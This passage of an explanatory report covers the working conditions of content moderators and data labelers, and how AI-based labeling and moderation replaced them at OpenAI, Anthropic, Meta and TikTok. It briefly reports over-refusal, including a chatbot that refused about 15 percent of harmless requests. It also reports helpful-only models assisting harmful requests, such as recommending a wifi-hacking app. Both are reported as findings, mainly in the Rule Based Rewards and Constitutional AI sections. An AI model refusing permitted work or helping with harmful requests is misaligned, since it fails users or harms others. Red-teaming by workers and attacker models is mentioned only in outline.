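Self-selection probably inflates the percentages here too, although confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal keep some of the worst-treated workers from taking part. The accounts are most useful for showing how the rules work, because workers in different countries and companies describe very similar rules.

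### Quotas, timers and monitoring

Moderators in Kenya at first had 70 seconds for each item and later 50, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*. In that time they had to read or watch the item, find any violation, decide what to do and apply a label. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that a former moderator described reading up to 700 violent or sexual texts a day. At 700 texts, an eight-hour day would allow about 41 seconds for each.

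Moderators who finish their quota early can't always rest. Employers track the share of time moderators spend active in the system, and managers send warning letters when it falls too low. One TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues about completing an hour's quota of 20 videos and then repeatedly refreshing an empty queue to keep that share up. Another said the company blocked YouTube and other sites on its computers, so moderators could not watch football or music during their breaks.

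Moderators who miss a target can also lose pay. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes a moderator who lost bonuses because automated metrics treated every decision as equally difficult. Under such a system, a moderator who replays a confusing video of ethnic violence to check the context risks earning less than one who guesses.

GIZ reports that some vendors also record keystrokes and errors in real time. Participants in the consultations for GIZ's *Engineered Precarities* (2026) described supervisors checking on workers by live video. Neither report measures how common such monitoring is. Sama stopped using its screen-monitoring software in 2023, but one of its workers told Fairwork that managers still controlled toilet breaks.

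Sama now sets daily targets automatically from a team's average performance, aiming to make them achievable within normal hours. Fairwork counted this as an improvement. But a target close to the average will leave many workers below it, and if they speed up to reach it, the average rises and so does the target.

In the United States, the pressure often comes from time limits. Of the AWU-CWA and TechEquity respondents, 69 percent had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker for the vendor Telus said that a task might allow five minutes for a three-hour YouTube video, and that any extra time was unpaid. A former worker on the platform Outlier had two hours to get an AI system to misbehave and would earn nothing if the attempt failed.

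### Short contracts and unpaid gaps

A Kenyan civil rights activist told CBS News that some contracts in Kenya last only a few days or weeks. Former Sama workers said that if they finished a six-month project in three months, they could lose the remaining three months' pay. They said their reward for fast work was a bottle of soda and two pieces of fried chicken. Sama denies pushing workers to go faster than its clients required.

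Fairwork found that Sama now matches contracts to the length of the project, which is an improvement on 2023. It still offers no permanent contracts, even to people who have worked there for years. Between contracts, workers are "benched", waiting without wages or benefits to find out whether Sama will rehire them. Several said that the threat of being benched kept them working longer hours and discouraged them from complaining. Moderators for other vendors may get very little notice. One told Abdelkadir and colleagues that coworkers got two days' notice that their contracts would not be renewed.

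Independent contractors have even less security. Some Kenyans who had worked through Remotasks, a platform run by Scale AI, told CBS News that the platform closed their accounts for supposed violations just before payday. The company replied that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. Remotasks later shut down in Kenya, locking out all its workers there. American contractors also risk losing access. In the US survey, 31 percent of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay.

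### Confidentiality agreements

Moderators sign agreements that forbid them to name the platform they work for, the location of the office or the kind of content they see. TBIJ reports that these agreements threaten harsh penalties. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting users' posts and keeping moderators safe from attacks by people whose content they remove. Some moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed feared such attacks. But agreements this broad also prevent workers from telling applicants what the job involves and make it harder for workers to find another job. A worker in the US survey said that confidentiality weakened résumés by keeping details out of them.

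The agreements also limit what clients learn about their suppliers. One former TikTok moderator described a project manager following the client's representative to the toilet to keep workers from speaking to the representative alone. Others said that vendors chose quiet employees to meet client representatives. A client can therefore visit a site regularly and still not hear about expired permits or canceled breaks. Some moderators managed to complain directly to clients, but one said nothing changed afterwards.

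Workers have looked for ways around the secrecy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to see the personal data that companies hold about them. *Auditing African Content Moderators’ Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) used the regulation to investigate conditions in Africa.

### Permits that depend on the employer

Vendors bring moderators from other African countries to hubs such as Kenya and Ghana, where the moderators depend on their employer for both wages and permission to stay. Those whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed typically arrived on permits much shorter than their contracts. The vendor was supposed to obtain longer permits after training and background checks, but these often never came. One moderator went to the Kenyan immigration office several times and learned that the vendor had not uploaded the documents properly.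 He suspected that this was deliberate, though the interviews cannot establish whether it was.

Without a valid permit, the same moderator had to bribe police officers who stopped him. Vendors promised to pay for an annual trip home, but workers whose permits had expired could not take it. Workers also found it difficult to leave the job, since they had already gone through the hardship of moving and often could not afford to move again. An employer whose workers cannot easily leave has little need to raise wages to keep them.

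### Whether the jobs pay well by local standards

Sama defends its pay mainly by comparing it with other local wages. According to Condia, the company wrote in January 2023 that it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*, Sama claimed to pay four times the local minimum wage. It added that over 60 percent of its male employees and over 70 percent of its female employees had been living on less than $1.90 a day before it hired them.

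For some workers the job was a step up. Coda Story describes a woman named Mercy for whom a regular wage of $180 a month was an improvement, though low by Kenyan standards. Sarah Roberts, who researches content moderation, told The Christian Science Monitor that job seekers in poorer countries might accept the psychological risk for an office job in the tech industry. The labelers who objected when the OpenAI project ended also seem to have preferred it to their alternatives.

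It is less clear how bad those alternatives are. CBS News reports youth unemployment in Kenya as high as 67 percent, while Fairwork cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9 percent for people aged 15 to 24. The two figures must rest on very different definitions of unemployment. Many young Kenyans probably have only informal, badly paid work.

Sama's claims about the minimum wage depend on which minimum it means, because Kenya has no universal one. When the OpenAI project ran, the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Junior labelers took home slightly less than that, although the comparison is a little unfair to Sama if the $1.52 is before tax. Sama's claim to pay four times the minimum must refer to a lower one, since four times the receptionist's minimum would have been about $6 an hour, well above the $3.74 at the top of Sama's own range.

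Sama said its monthly pay was equivalent to $30 to $45 an hour in the United States, about 25 times its actual hourly rate. Prices in Kenya are lower than in the United States, but not by nearly that much, so the comparison overstates what the pay could buy.

A living wage is a better test because it measures whether workers can support themselves and their dependents decently. Sama says it follows the Anker methodology, a standard way to calculate a living wage, and in 2023 Fairwork gave it credit for promising to pay at that level. By August 2025, Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings ($238), nearly 50% more than the basic pay on the OpenAI project, before adjusting for inflation. Fairwork still withdrew the credit, because Sama had left dependents out of its food costs and its pay floor was lower than independent estimates that included them. Food is usually the largest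 expense in a poor household. Mercy shared a room with her two daughters, her mother and her sister, so counting only the worker's food would badly understate what a family like hers needs.

Sama's pay therefore falls short of a living wage, by an amount that depends on the size of a worker's family. Workers told Fairwork that they lived hand to mouth and sometimes borrowed to get by. Fairwork also confirmed that they earned more than the legal minimum and were paid on time. Sama's overall score fell from five out of ten in 2023 to three in 2025, partly because Fairwork could not confirm that the company had kept seven of its earlier promises. Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks evidence of good practice, so a missing point does not prove bad practice.

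The claim that these jobs bring formal employment is better supported. Sama's fixed-term workers have written contracts, paid leave and private health insurance, although its casual workers get neither the leave nor the insurance. Remotasks offered piecework with no employment contract. Even in the United States, only 23 percent of the data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had health insurance through their employer.

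American pay was also far below the $30 to $45 in Sama's comparison. The median was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Many spent unpaid time waiting for tasks. Someone who earned the median but waited another eight unpaid hours a week would make less than $12 an hour overall.

### Experts and people who label harmful material

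Vendors recruit experts for some AI training, but an advanced degree doesn't guarantee higher pay. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had looked for biologists but then given them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Another said everyone earned the same whatever they did. Their survey reports pay by type of employment, not by qualification, so it cannot show whether experts earn more on average or whether demand has shifted toward them.

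People who label harmful material would probably gain little from such a shift. They need fluency in a language, knowledge of local slang and politics, and a tolerance for disturbing content, and vendors have found workers with all three in Nairobi at low wages. Labeling for specialized subjects can also expose people to disturbing material for little pay. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Rojas (2025) reports that people must sort thousands of crime scene images for an AI system to learn to write autopsy reports, and that AI training work generally pays just a few dollars.

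American workers were not reliably paid extra for severe items either. Seventy percent of those surveyed had received a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or change projects, but 11 percent said they would be fired if they did not sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and cats being tortured said that anyone who opted out might have no other tasks available.

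## How an AI system takes over the labeling

OpenAI began buying labels for harmful text from Sama in November 2021. Within two years, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a method for getting such labels from a model instead. In both methods, people write rules and a model applies them. Anthropic wanted the labels to train a chatbot, while OpenAI designed its method to sort posts on online platforms.

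### Critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues set out to train a harmless chatbot without human labels of which responses were harmful. They started from a helpful-only model, which had learned from human feedback to be as useful as possible and had no training in refusing harmful requests. For example, when a user asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended a hacking app.

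The researchers showed the model its own response and told it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal. In its critique, the model wrote that hacking a neighbor's wifi invades their privacy. The researchers then told it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the model's new version advised against the hack and mentioned the legal risk. Each such pair of instructions formed one principle. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them quite similar, and called the set a constitution.

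Every prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each with a randomly chosen principle. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed less. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. With large models, asking for a revision directly worked about as well, but the researchers kept the critiques because they might give some insight into the model's reasoning. They then trained a new chatbot on the revised responses, mixed with ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful.

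### Comparisons made by a model

In the second stage, a separate model, called the feedback model, replaced the annotator who picks the less harmful of two responses. The new chatbot wrote two responses to each prompt. The feedback model then received the conversation, both responses and a randomly chosen principle, formatted as a multiple-choice question. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

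An annotator usually records only a choice, but the feedback model also gives a degree of confidence. Suppose it gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other words. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8, the total for A and B, gives 75 percent for A, which becomes the label. Under the usual formula for preference models, this label trains the model to score A about 1.1 points above B.

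When the researchers had the feedback model reason in writing before it answered, its labels usually came out close to 0 or 100 percent. Chatbots trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by capping the labels at 60 percent, which requires a lead of only 0.4 points, compared with 4.6 points for a label of 99 percent.

The preference model learned from both these AI comparisons of harm and human comparisons of helpfulness. Its scores then guided the chatbot's training in a step called reinforcement learning, just as they would have if humans had also labeled harm.

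Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, judged the resulting chatbots less harmful than ones trained on human labels. But the test somewhat favored the new method, because the judges had instructions to prefer responses that explained the objection, while the crowdworkers who made the older labels had tended to reward evasive refusals.

Too much training on AI feedback also led chatbots to add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their responses to most hostile prompts. The preference model evidently scored such responses highly, so a person had to read them to notice the problem.

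### The people in the Constitutional AI experiment

Bai and colleagues suggested that "we may no longer need an army of human red teamers" to do what they called rather unsavory work. Anthropic's April 2023 policy memo *Constitutional AI*, which has the same title as the paper, goes further and lists as an advantage that the method "does not require exposing human crowdworkers to potentially offensive model outputs". Readers can check this claim against the paper's own figures.

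| Input to the experiment | Number | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts for both stages | 42,496 | Crowdworkers |
| Hostile prompts for both stages | 140,335 | A model |
| Extra hostile prompts for reinforcement learning | 491,142 | A model |
| Harmlessness comparisons for training | 182,831 | A model |
| Helpfulness comparisons for training | 135,296 | Crowdworkers |
| Harmlessness comparisons for testing | 8,135 | Crowdworkers |
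| Helpfulness comparisons for testing | 10,274 | Crowdworkers |

AI made all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons used in training, each between two responses to a hostile prompt. A company that relied on people would have collected fewer; Bai and colleagues put the usual number of human labels at tens of thousands. The method therefore probably spared crowdworkers tens of thousands of comparisons, rather than all 182,831.

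Crowdworkers had also written 23 percent of the hostile prompts used in those comparisons, by chatting with a model and trying to bait it into saying something harmful. Each prompt was one turn in a conversation, so workers who wrote several in a row had to read the model's responses in between. Many also rated how harmful the conversation had become, although the new chatbots were not trained on these ratings.

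The researchers reused human-written prompts from earlier studies, so the experiment required no new red-teaming. Companies can reuse prompts like these for many models, and a model can write more of them. People wrote only about 6 percent of the hostile prompts in the experiment, counting the extra prompts for reinforcement learning. But the model wrote its prompts by imitating examples that presumably came from people.

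Testing the chatbots still exposed crowdworkers to harmful content. To make the 8,135 harmlessness comparisons, they wrote the user's side of each conversation and read two responses at every step, or about 16,000 responses in all. They compared 24 versions of the chatbots. Those trained only to be helpful became more willing to assist with dangerous requests as training continued.

With Constitutional AI, people therefore no longer had to read pairs of responses to produce training labels about harm. The red-teamers who had supplied prompts and the crowdworkers who tested the chatbots were still exposed to harmful content. Anthropic's claim is accurate for training labels but does not describe the whole experiment.

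### Labeling from a written policy

Constitutional AI largely lets the model decide what is harmful. A platform has its own rules, though, and needs a model to follow them, including the arbitrary ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to get GPT-4, the company's language model at the time, to apply such rules.

Policy experts write a guideline, then label a small number of posts to create a golden set. GPT-4 labels the same posts using the guideline, without access to the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels and look for ambiguities in the guideline. They clarify the wording and repeat the test until they are satisfied.

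Suppose a guideline bans "instructions for killing someone", and the golden set includes a scene from a crime novel in which a character poisons a neighbor. The experts consider the scene acceptable, but GPT-4 labels it a violation. When they ask for the reasoning, GPT-4's explanation is that the scene names a method and the guideline has no exception for fiction. The experts might then add an exception for stories that leave out the dose. Under this procedure, a question like the one a labeler in Nairobi sent OpenAI would lead to a clearer rule.

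OpenAI said this method cut the time needed to develop or change a policy from months to hours. Moderators need time to learn a new rule and may interpret it differently from one another, while a model can apply the new text at once. The company also said AI could "relieve the mental burden of a large number of human moderators", though it kept people to handle complex edge cases and monitor the results. The claim about relieving moderators is plausible for routine posts, but OpenAI gave no figures on how many moderators the method had spared or how much they would otherwise have read.

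The experts still have to read the golden set, and probably more than one such set. Several rounds of rewriting fit the guideline to the posts in the set, so agreement on those posts is weak evidence of agreement on new ones. A fair test requires new posts that a person has labeled. The experts may also gradually settle for a rule that is easy for GPT-4 to apply, even if it differs from the one they wanted.

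### Training a small model on a large model's labels

Running a large model on every post would be slow and expensive for a big platform. OpenAI therefore suggested an optional last step, in which GPT-4 labels a large batch of posts and developers train a much smaller model to reproduce its labels. GPT-4's labeling replaces the kind that OpenAI had bought from Sama.

The small model also learns GPT-4's mistakes. When dozens of people label a dataset, one person's misunderstanding affects only the posts that person labels, and others may label similar posts correctly. If GPT-4 misinterprets a slang word, it will probably misinterpret it in every post that contains it, and the small model will learn the same mistake. Developers can discover the mistake only by comparing GPT-4's labels with those of someone who knows the slang.

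### How few human labels training can need

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, applied a similar idea to chatbots at OpenAI. They thought that Constitutional AI's general principles left the model too much discretion. They also found that models graded responses less accurately when given a large policy all at once. So they split the policy into simple statements about a response, for example that it contains a short apology, that it refuses the request, or that it criticizes the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these probabilities feed into the chatbot's reward, the score that guides its training:

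total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here r is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is the grader's probability for one statement, and each w is that statement's weight. If the preference model gives a poison recipe 2 points and a polite refusal 0.5, "refuses" has a weight of 2 and "complies" a weight of −1, and the grader is certain that the refusal refuses and the recipe complies, then the refusal scores 2.5 in total and the recipe scores 1.

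The researchers ranked responses according to the policy, then used software to set the weights so that, as far as possible, each better response scored at least one point higher than each worse one. Setting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 for each type of request.

People labeled very little of the training data. The researchers labeled 518 responses as a golden set for improving the grader's instructions. Software collected 6,700 prompts, and a model wrote four responses to each. For comparison, the researchers trained another chatbot on ratings from annotators who had been labeling similar prompts for months. They rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 7, or about 27,000 responses if they covered all 6,700 prompts.

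In a blind evaluation, the chatbot trained on annotators' ratings gave no unsafe responses but refused about 15 percent of harmless requests. The chatbot trained with the grader gave unsafe responses in about 3 percent of cases and refused about 3 percent of harmless requests. Mu and colleagues consider the second result the better balance, though a company worried mostly about unsafe responses might prefer the first.

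The difference may not reflect the quality of human judgment. The annotators' data at first contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the chatbot trained on it refused every harmless request in the evaluation until the researchers corrected the data. Some annotators also favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Better instructions might have prevented both problems.

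Testing took more human labels than training did. OpenAI's researchers sorted 1,338 test prompts by hand, and for the blind evaluation they judged 1,059 responses from three chatbots to another 353 prompts. Much of this material was deliberately harmless because the researchers wanted to measure unnecessary refusals. Apart from the annotators who supplied the comparison data, the people still exposed to harmful content in this experiment were mainly the company's own researchers.

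The method also relied on older human labels. The software that collected the prompts included a moderation model similar to OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that detects harmful text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers build such classifiers by manually curating thousands of safe and unsafe examples. The count of 518 human labels excludes whatever people had to read to build that earlier model.

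### Harmful text that no person wrote

A classifier needs harmful examples to learn from, and a model can now write these as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers used a constitution that divides content into categories. A helpful-only model wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removed examples in which the first had refused by mistake, and the researchers varied the rest to cover more cases. The developers ask for either a harmful or a harmless response, so they already know the intended label and no one has to assign it afterward.

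Harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones, because a classifier trained on examples that mention poison only in murder plots may block a nurse's question about poisoning. The constitution for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, specifies both what to block and what to allow, including journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The developers use this constitution to produce harmless prompts that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

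Synthetic data could spare people more than AI comparisons do, because it also replaces the prompts that red-teamers used to write. But a model can generate only the kinds of harmful content that its instructions and training cover. Someone has to notice a new scam or code word before the constitution can include it, and check whether the synthetic text resembles what real users write. The approach also suits text better than the worst images, because a company could not lawfully build a training set of synthetic child abuse images in the many countries that ban them.

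According to *RSafe* (2025), Meta trained Llama Guard 3, a model that checks both users' prompts and chatbots' responses, on a mixture of synthetic and human-labeled examples.

As models do more of the writing and grading, the written instructions have grown longer. Bai and colleagues used 16 short principles in 2022. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that the 2026 constitution for Anthropic's Claude models has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words. The study used this document to produce training text, and a single model, Claude Opus 5, wrote, rewrote and scored the examples.

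### Models that apply any policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model produces a label and its reasoning. The developer can change the policy by editing its text, without collecting new examples or retraining the model. A video game forum, for instance, could write a rule about posts on cheating and start using it the same day.

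These models still depend on human labels. OpenAI first developed the approach for internal use and trained the internal version by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. It also tested the public models against a golden set of labeled texts. The larger model labeled 46.3 percent of the texts correctly under several policies at once, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

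OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. This gives companies a reason to keep collecting labels for their most serious risks, although the labels could come from AI. Speed is another limitation, so for some subjects, such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant texts and passes only those to the slower model.

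Other developers have since released similar models. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that accepts a custom policy and can show its reasoning, so an auditor can see which rule it applied. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests a small model called Shieldstral on the rules of the social network Bluesky. The model received the full policy and scored each post ten times, once for each type of harm. A post counted as safe if every score was below 0.5, and otherwise it got the label with the highest score.

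Models that need no extra training could particularly help small platforms that cannot afford a labeling project. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports that, without such training, open-weight models with reasoning ability detected harmful Bluesky posts as accurately as proprietary ones. The researchers compared the models' labels with decisions Bluesky's moderation service had already made. A new platform would have no past decisions to compare against, so it would need people to label at least a test sample.

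### What a label costs

No reliable recent figure seems to exist for the cost of an AI label on harmful content. The Sama contract gives an approximate price for human labels. OpenAI's hourly rate works out to between 45 and 75 cents per passage at the pace the workers described, and $1.61 at the pace Sama described.

An AI label for a short passage probably costs much less than a human one, since a model can process it in seconds. But the cost of careful AI labeling is not negligible. OpenAI says that in some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of total computing power. OpenAI did not publish the number of items or the cost of the computing, so we can't calculate a price per label from that share. A fair comparison would also include the cost of the experts who write the policy, label the golden set and check the results.

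### The current mix of human and AI labels

Recent reports from Anthropic and OpenAI show that both companies still use people as well as AI, but don't give the proportions. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions synthetic data from other models, and says that workers on data work platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The last two are close to the tasks that people still did in the 2022 experiment. Preference selection could mean comparing responses for helpfulness alone, as crowdworkers did in that experiment, or for harm as well.

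The summaries of training data that companies publish under EU rules are no more specific. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data without indicating whether people or models supplied the preferences. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists safety as a possible use of synthetic data and adds that "OpenAI and our vendors create data". Its only example of human-made data comes from experienced professionals doing office-type work, so readers cannot tell whether vendors also labeled harmful material.

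Tests of finished models also use prompts from both AI and people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts for one set of tests, trying to trick the chatbot into giving dangerous help. Other prompts came from human red-teaming and real users' conversations.

OpenAI has said that Astra is the first model it trained with significant supervision from other models (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Mu and colleagues had already trained chatbots with an AI grader in 2024, so OpenAI presumably means that models now do much more of this work, or do it for more than safety. "Supervising" could also include monitoring the training run for misbehavior, which would not replace any labelers.

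## What happened when Meta and TikTok replaced moderators

When a platform uses an AI system to label posts, the label usually determines whether a post stays up, so a post labeled as graphic violence comes down. The largest test of this so far is at Meta and TikTok. Both companies have cut moderation jobs, starting with different workers. Meta set out to drop vendors and rely more on its own experts, while TikTok mostly cut its own employees in Western Europe and gave part of their work to vendors.

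### Meta's plan and how fast it moved

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement "over the next few years". It said software was better suited than people to repetitive review of graphic content and to areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still design and evaluate the systems and make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals of disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

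Handing graphic content to AI could be a real improvement for moderators, and some of those Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed had asked for something similar. But Meta justified the change on grounds of accuracy and speed and did not mention reviewers' health. Reports to law enforcement presumably often concern child sexual abuse, so the people who still handle them still see some of the worst material.

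Meta also said it would rely less on vendors. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that Meta did not name the vendors it would drop and that the company has thousands of outside moderators. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have reviewed posts for Meta.

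The change went faster than "a few years" suggests. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report from June that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. Half of the requests may be much less than half of the difficult work, because it makes sense for a company to start with the posts that AI handles best.

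Sources told the Financial Times that Meta's main purpose in replacing moderators was to help pay for its investments in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said its reason was better quality. Meta may have had both motives, and the savings would be large even if quality stayed the same.

The models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals, so moderators helped train the systems that replaced them. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The switch makes the company's test results harder to interpret, because a result for one model is weak evidence of how another performs.

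### Meta's performance figures

Meta's main evidence is its claim that, on average, the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* traces both figures to tests since March. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a November statement in which Meta attributed the same figures to its "latest tests". In the five months between, Meta was expanding the systems and changing the underlying model, so it is odd that neither figure changed. Perhaps the company was still quoting its earlier results.

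Meta has a sensible procedure for testing its AI systems. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. But Meta did not publish how many posts it tested, how it chose them, or who decided the right answer when the AI and a reviewer disagreed. If the experienced reviewers decided, their errors would count as correct answers.

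A relative figure also means little without the number of mistakes human reviewers make. If 100 of every 1,000 posts they remove are harmless, a system that makes 13 percent fewer mistakes would wrongly remove 87. If only 20 are harmless, the system would wrongly remove about 17, a difference users would hardly notice.

The 13 percent is also an average, which can improve while some users get worse decisions. The invented numbers below produce exactly Meta's figure.

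| Test posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in English | 90 | 72 | 20% fewer |
| 100 in other languages | 10 | 15 | 50% more |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 87 | 13% fewer |

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online. It previously covered about 80 languages. Processing a language is much easier than judging its slang and politics as well as a native speaker does, and Meta has not published error rates by language.

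The same problem arises with severity if the test counts every mistake equally, because wrongly removing a joke then counts as much as leaving up a video of a child being beaten. Futurism, where Dupré works, found that Meta had left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them. A few such cases cannot establish an error rate, but mistakes of this kind matter most, and an average does not show them.

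Meta's results for particular types of content are more impressive. In March it reported that its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The AI also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and user reports about impersonation of the most imitated celebrities fell by over 80 percent. Mistakes fell by only 13 percent overall, so if the tests are comparable, some other categories must have improved much less or got worse. Meta had singled out graphic content as work for AI, but none of these results concerns graphic violence, so they don't show how well the AI handles the material most likely to harm moderators.

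Meta's regular enforcement reports could eventually fill some of these gaps. Meta moved them from a quarterly to a half-yearly schedule in 2026, as it explained in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The enforcement figures in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cover the second half of 2025, so they predate most of the replacement of moderators.

### Errors and appeals at Meta

Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favorable account in November 2026. They described "skeleton teams" after layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Dupré recounts that one employee repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed. Employees also said the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down legitimate posts.

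People inside Meta had made similar complaints to the Financial Times in June. They said that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, that the rollout was too fast, and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure performance. Meta rejected the criticism. These employees were anonymous, and some may have feared for their jobs, but two newspapers heard much the same thing five months apart from people who work with the systems. Their accounts are good evidence of the kinds of errors that occur, but not of how often they occur. They are also compatible with Meta's 13 percent, as the invented numbers above show.

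Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group counts only the cases it learns of, and more users may have reported takedowns to it as the issue got attention. The six months also began before the March rollout, and some of the takedowns may have been justified.

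Sources disagree about whether wrongly banned users can get a person at Meta to review their appeals. Meta said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only to more AI. Both could be accurate if software rejects or closes many appeals before a person sees them, but then Meta's statement would cover fewer appeals than it seems to. One employee told the Guardian that even users who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help. Meta replied that users can appeal if they think it made the wrong decision.

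### TikTok's cuts

TikTok began cutting moderators before Meta announced its plan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) covers an early round in Britain, and *TikTok Announce Redundancies* (2025), from the Irish union CWU, covers one in Dublin. Dan Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) lists several later rounds. The TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok* is a joint letter about the London cuts. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) covers the latest large round.

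| Announced | Place | Jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | United Kingdom | At least 125 at risk, of about 500 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| March 2025 | Dublin | Up to 300 | CWU |
| Summer 2025 | Netherlands | 300 | Dan Israel |
| Summer 2025 | Germany (Berlin) | 150 | Dan Israel |
| August 2025 | London | 300 | Dan Israel |
| August 2025 | London | Over 400 | TUC |
| July 2026 | Dublin | 667 | Dan Israel |
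| July 2026 | Dublin | About 300 after new posts | The Irish Times |

The higher London figure is probably more accurate, because The Independent attributes a figure of 400 to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The 2026 Dublin figures differ because TikTok planned to cut 667 posts and create about 320, a net loss of nearly 350, which is slightly more than the 300 that most reports mention. The cuts in the table from March 2025 on total between 1,350 and 1,500 jobs. This total includes some people who were not moderators and omits cuts of unknown size in Asia and Africa. It also omits a further Dublin round in September 2026, which *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported only weeks after the previous one.

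The true total is probably much higher. TikTok's EU reports show 2,616 fewer moderators in the first half of 2026 than in October 2024, a fall of 41 percent. The cuts announced in Dublin, the Netherlands and Germany during that period account for 750 of these. Adding 400 from London, whose staff may also have moderated posts for EU countries, brings the total to 1,150, less than half of the fall. The others may have worked for vendors or left without TikTok replacing them.

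TikTok's Irish workforce also shrank faster than the company's announcements suggest. TikTok employed almost 3,000 people in Ireland in March 2025 and, according to RTÉ, about 2,500 that September. Dan Israel reports that the 667 posts in the July 2026 cuts were 40 percent of the Irish workforce, which implies a total of only about 1,670. So TikTok had lost about 1,300 people in Ireland before those cuts, more than four times the 300 it announced in March 2025. Not all of them were moderators, but the numbers are consistent with an accusation by Irish unions, recorded in Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025), that the company kept dismissing people in small "quiet" batches.

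These numbers are still small compared with TikTok's whole safety workforce, which OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025) puts at 40,000 people worldwide. Most of TikTok's moderation happened outside the offices covered in the news.

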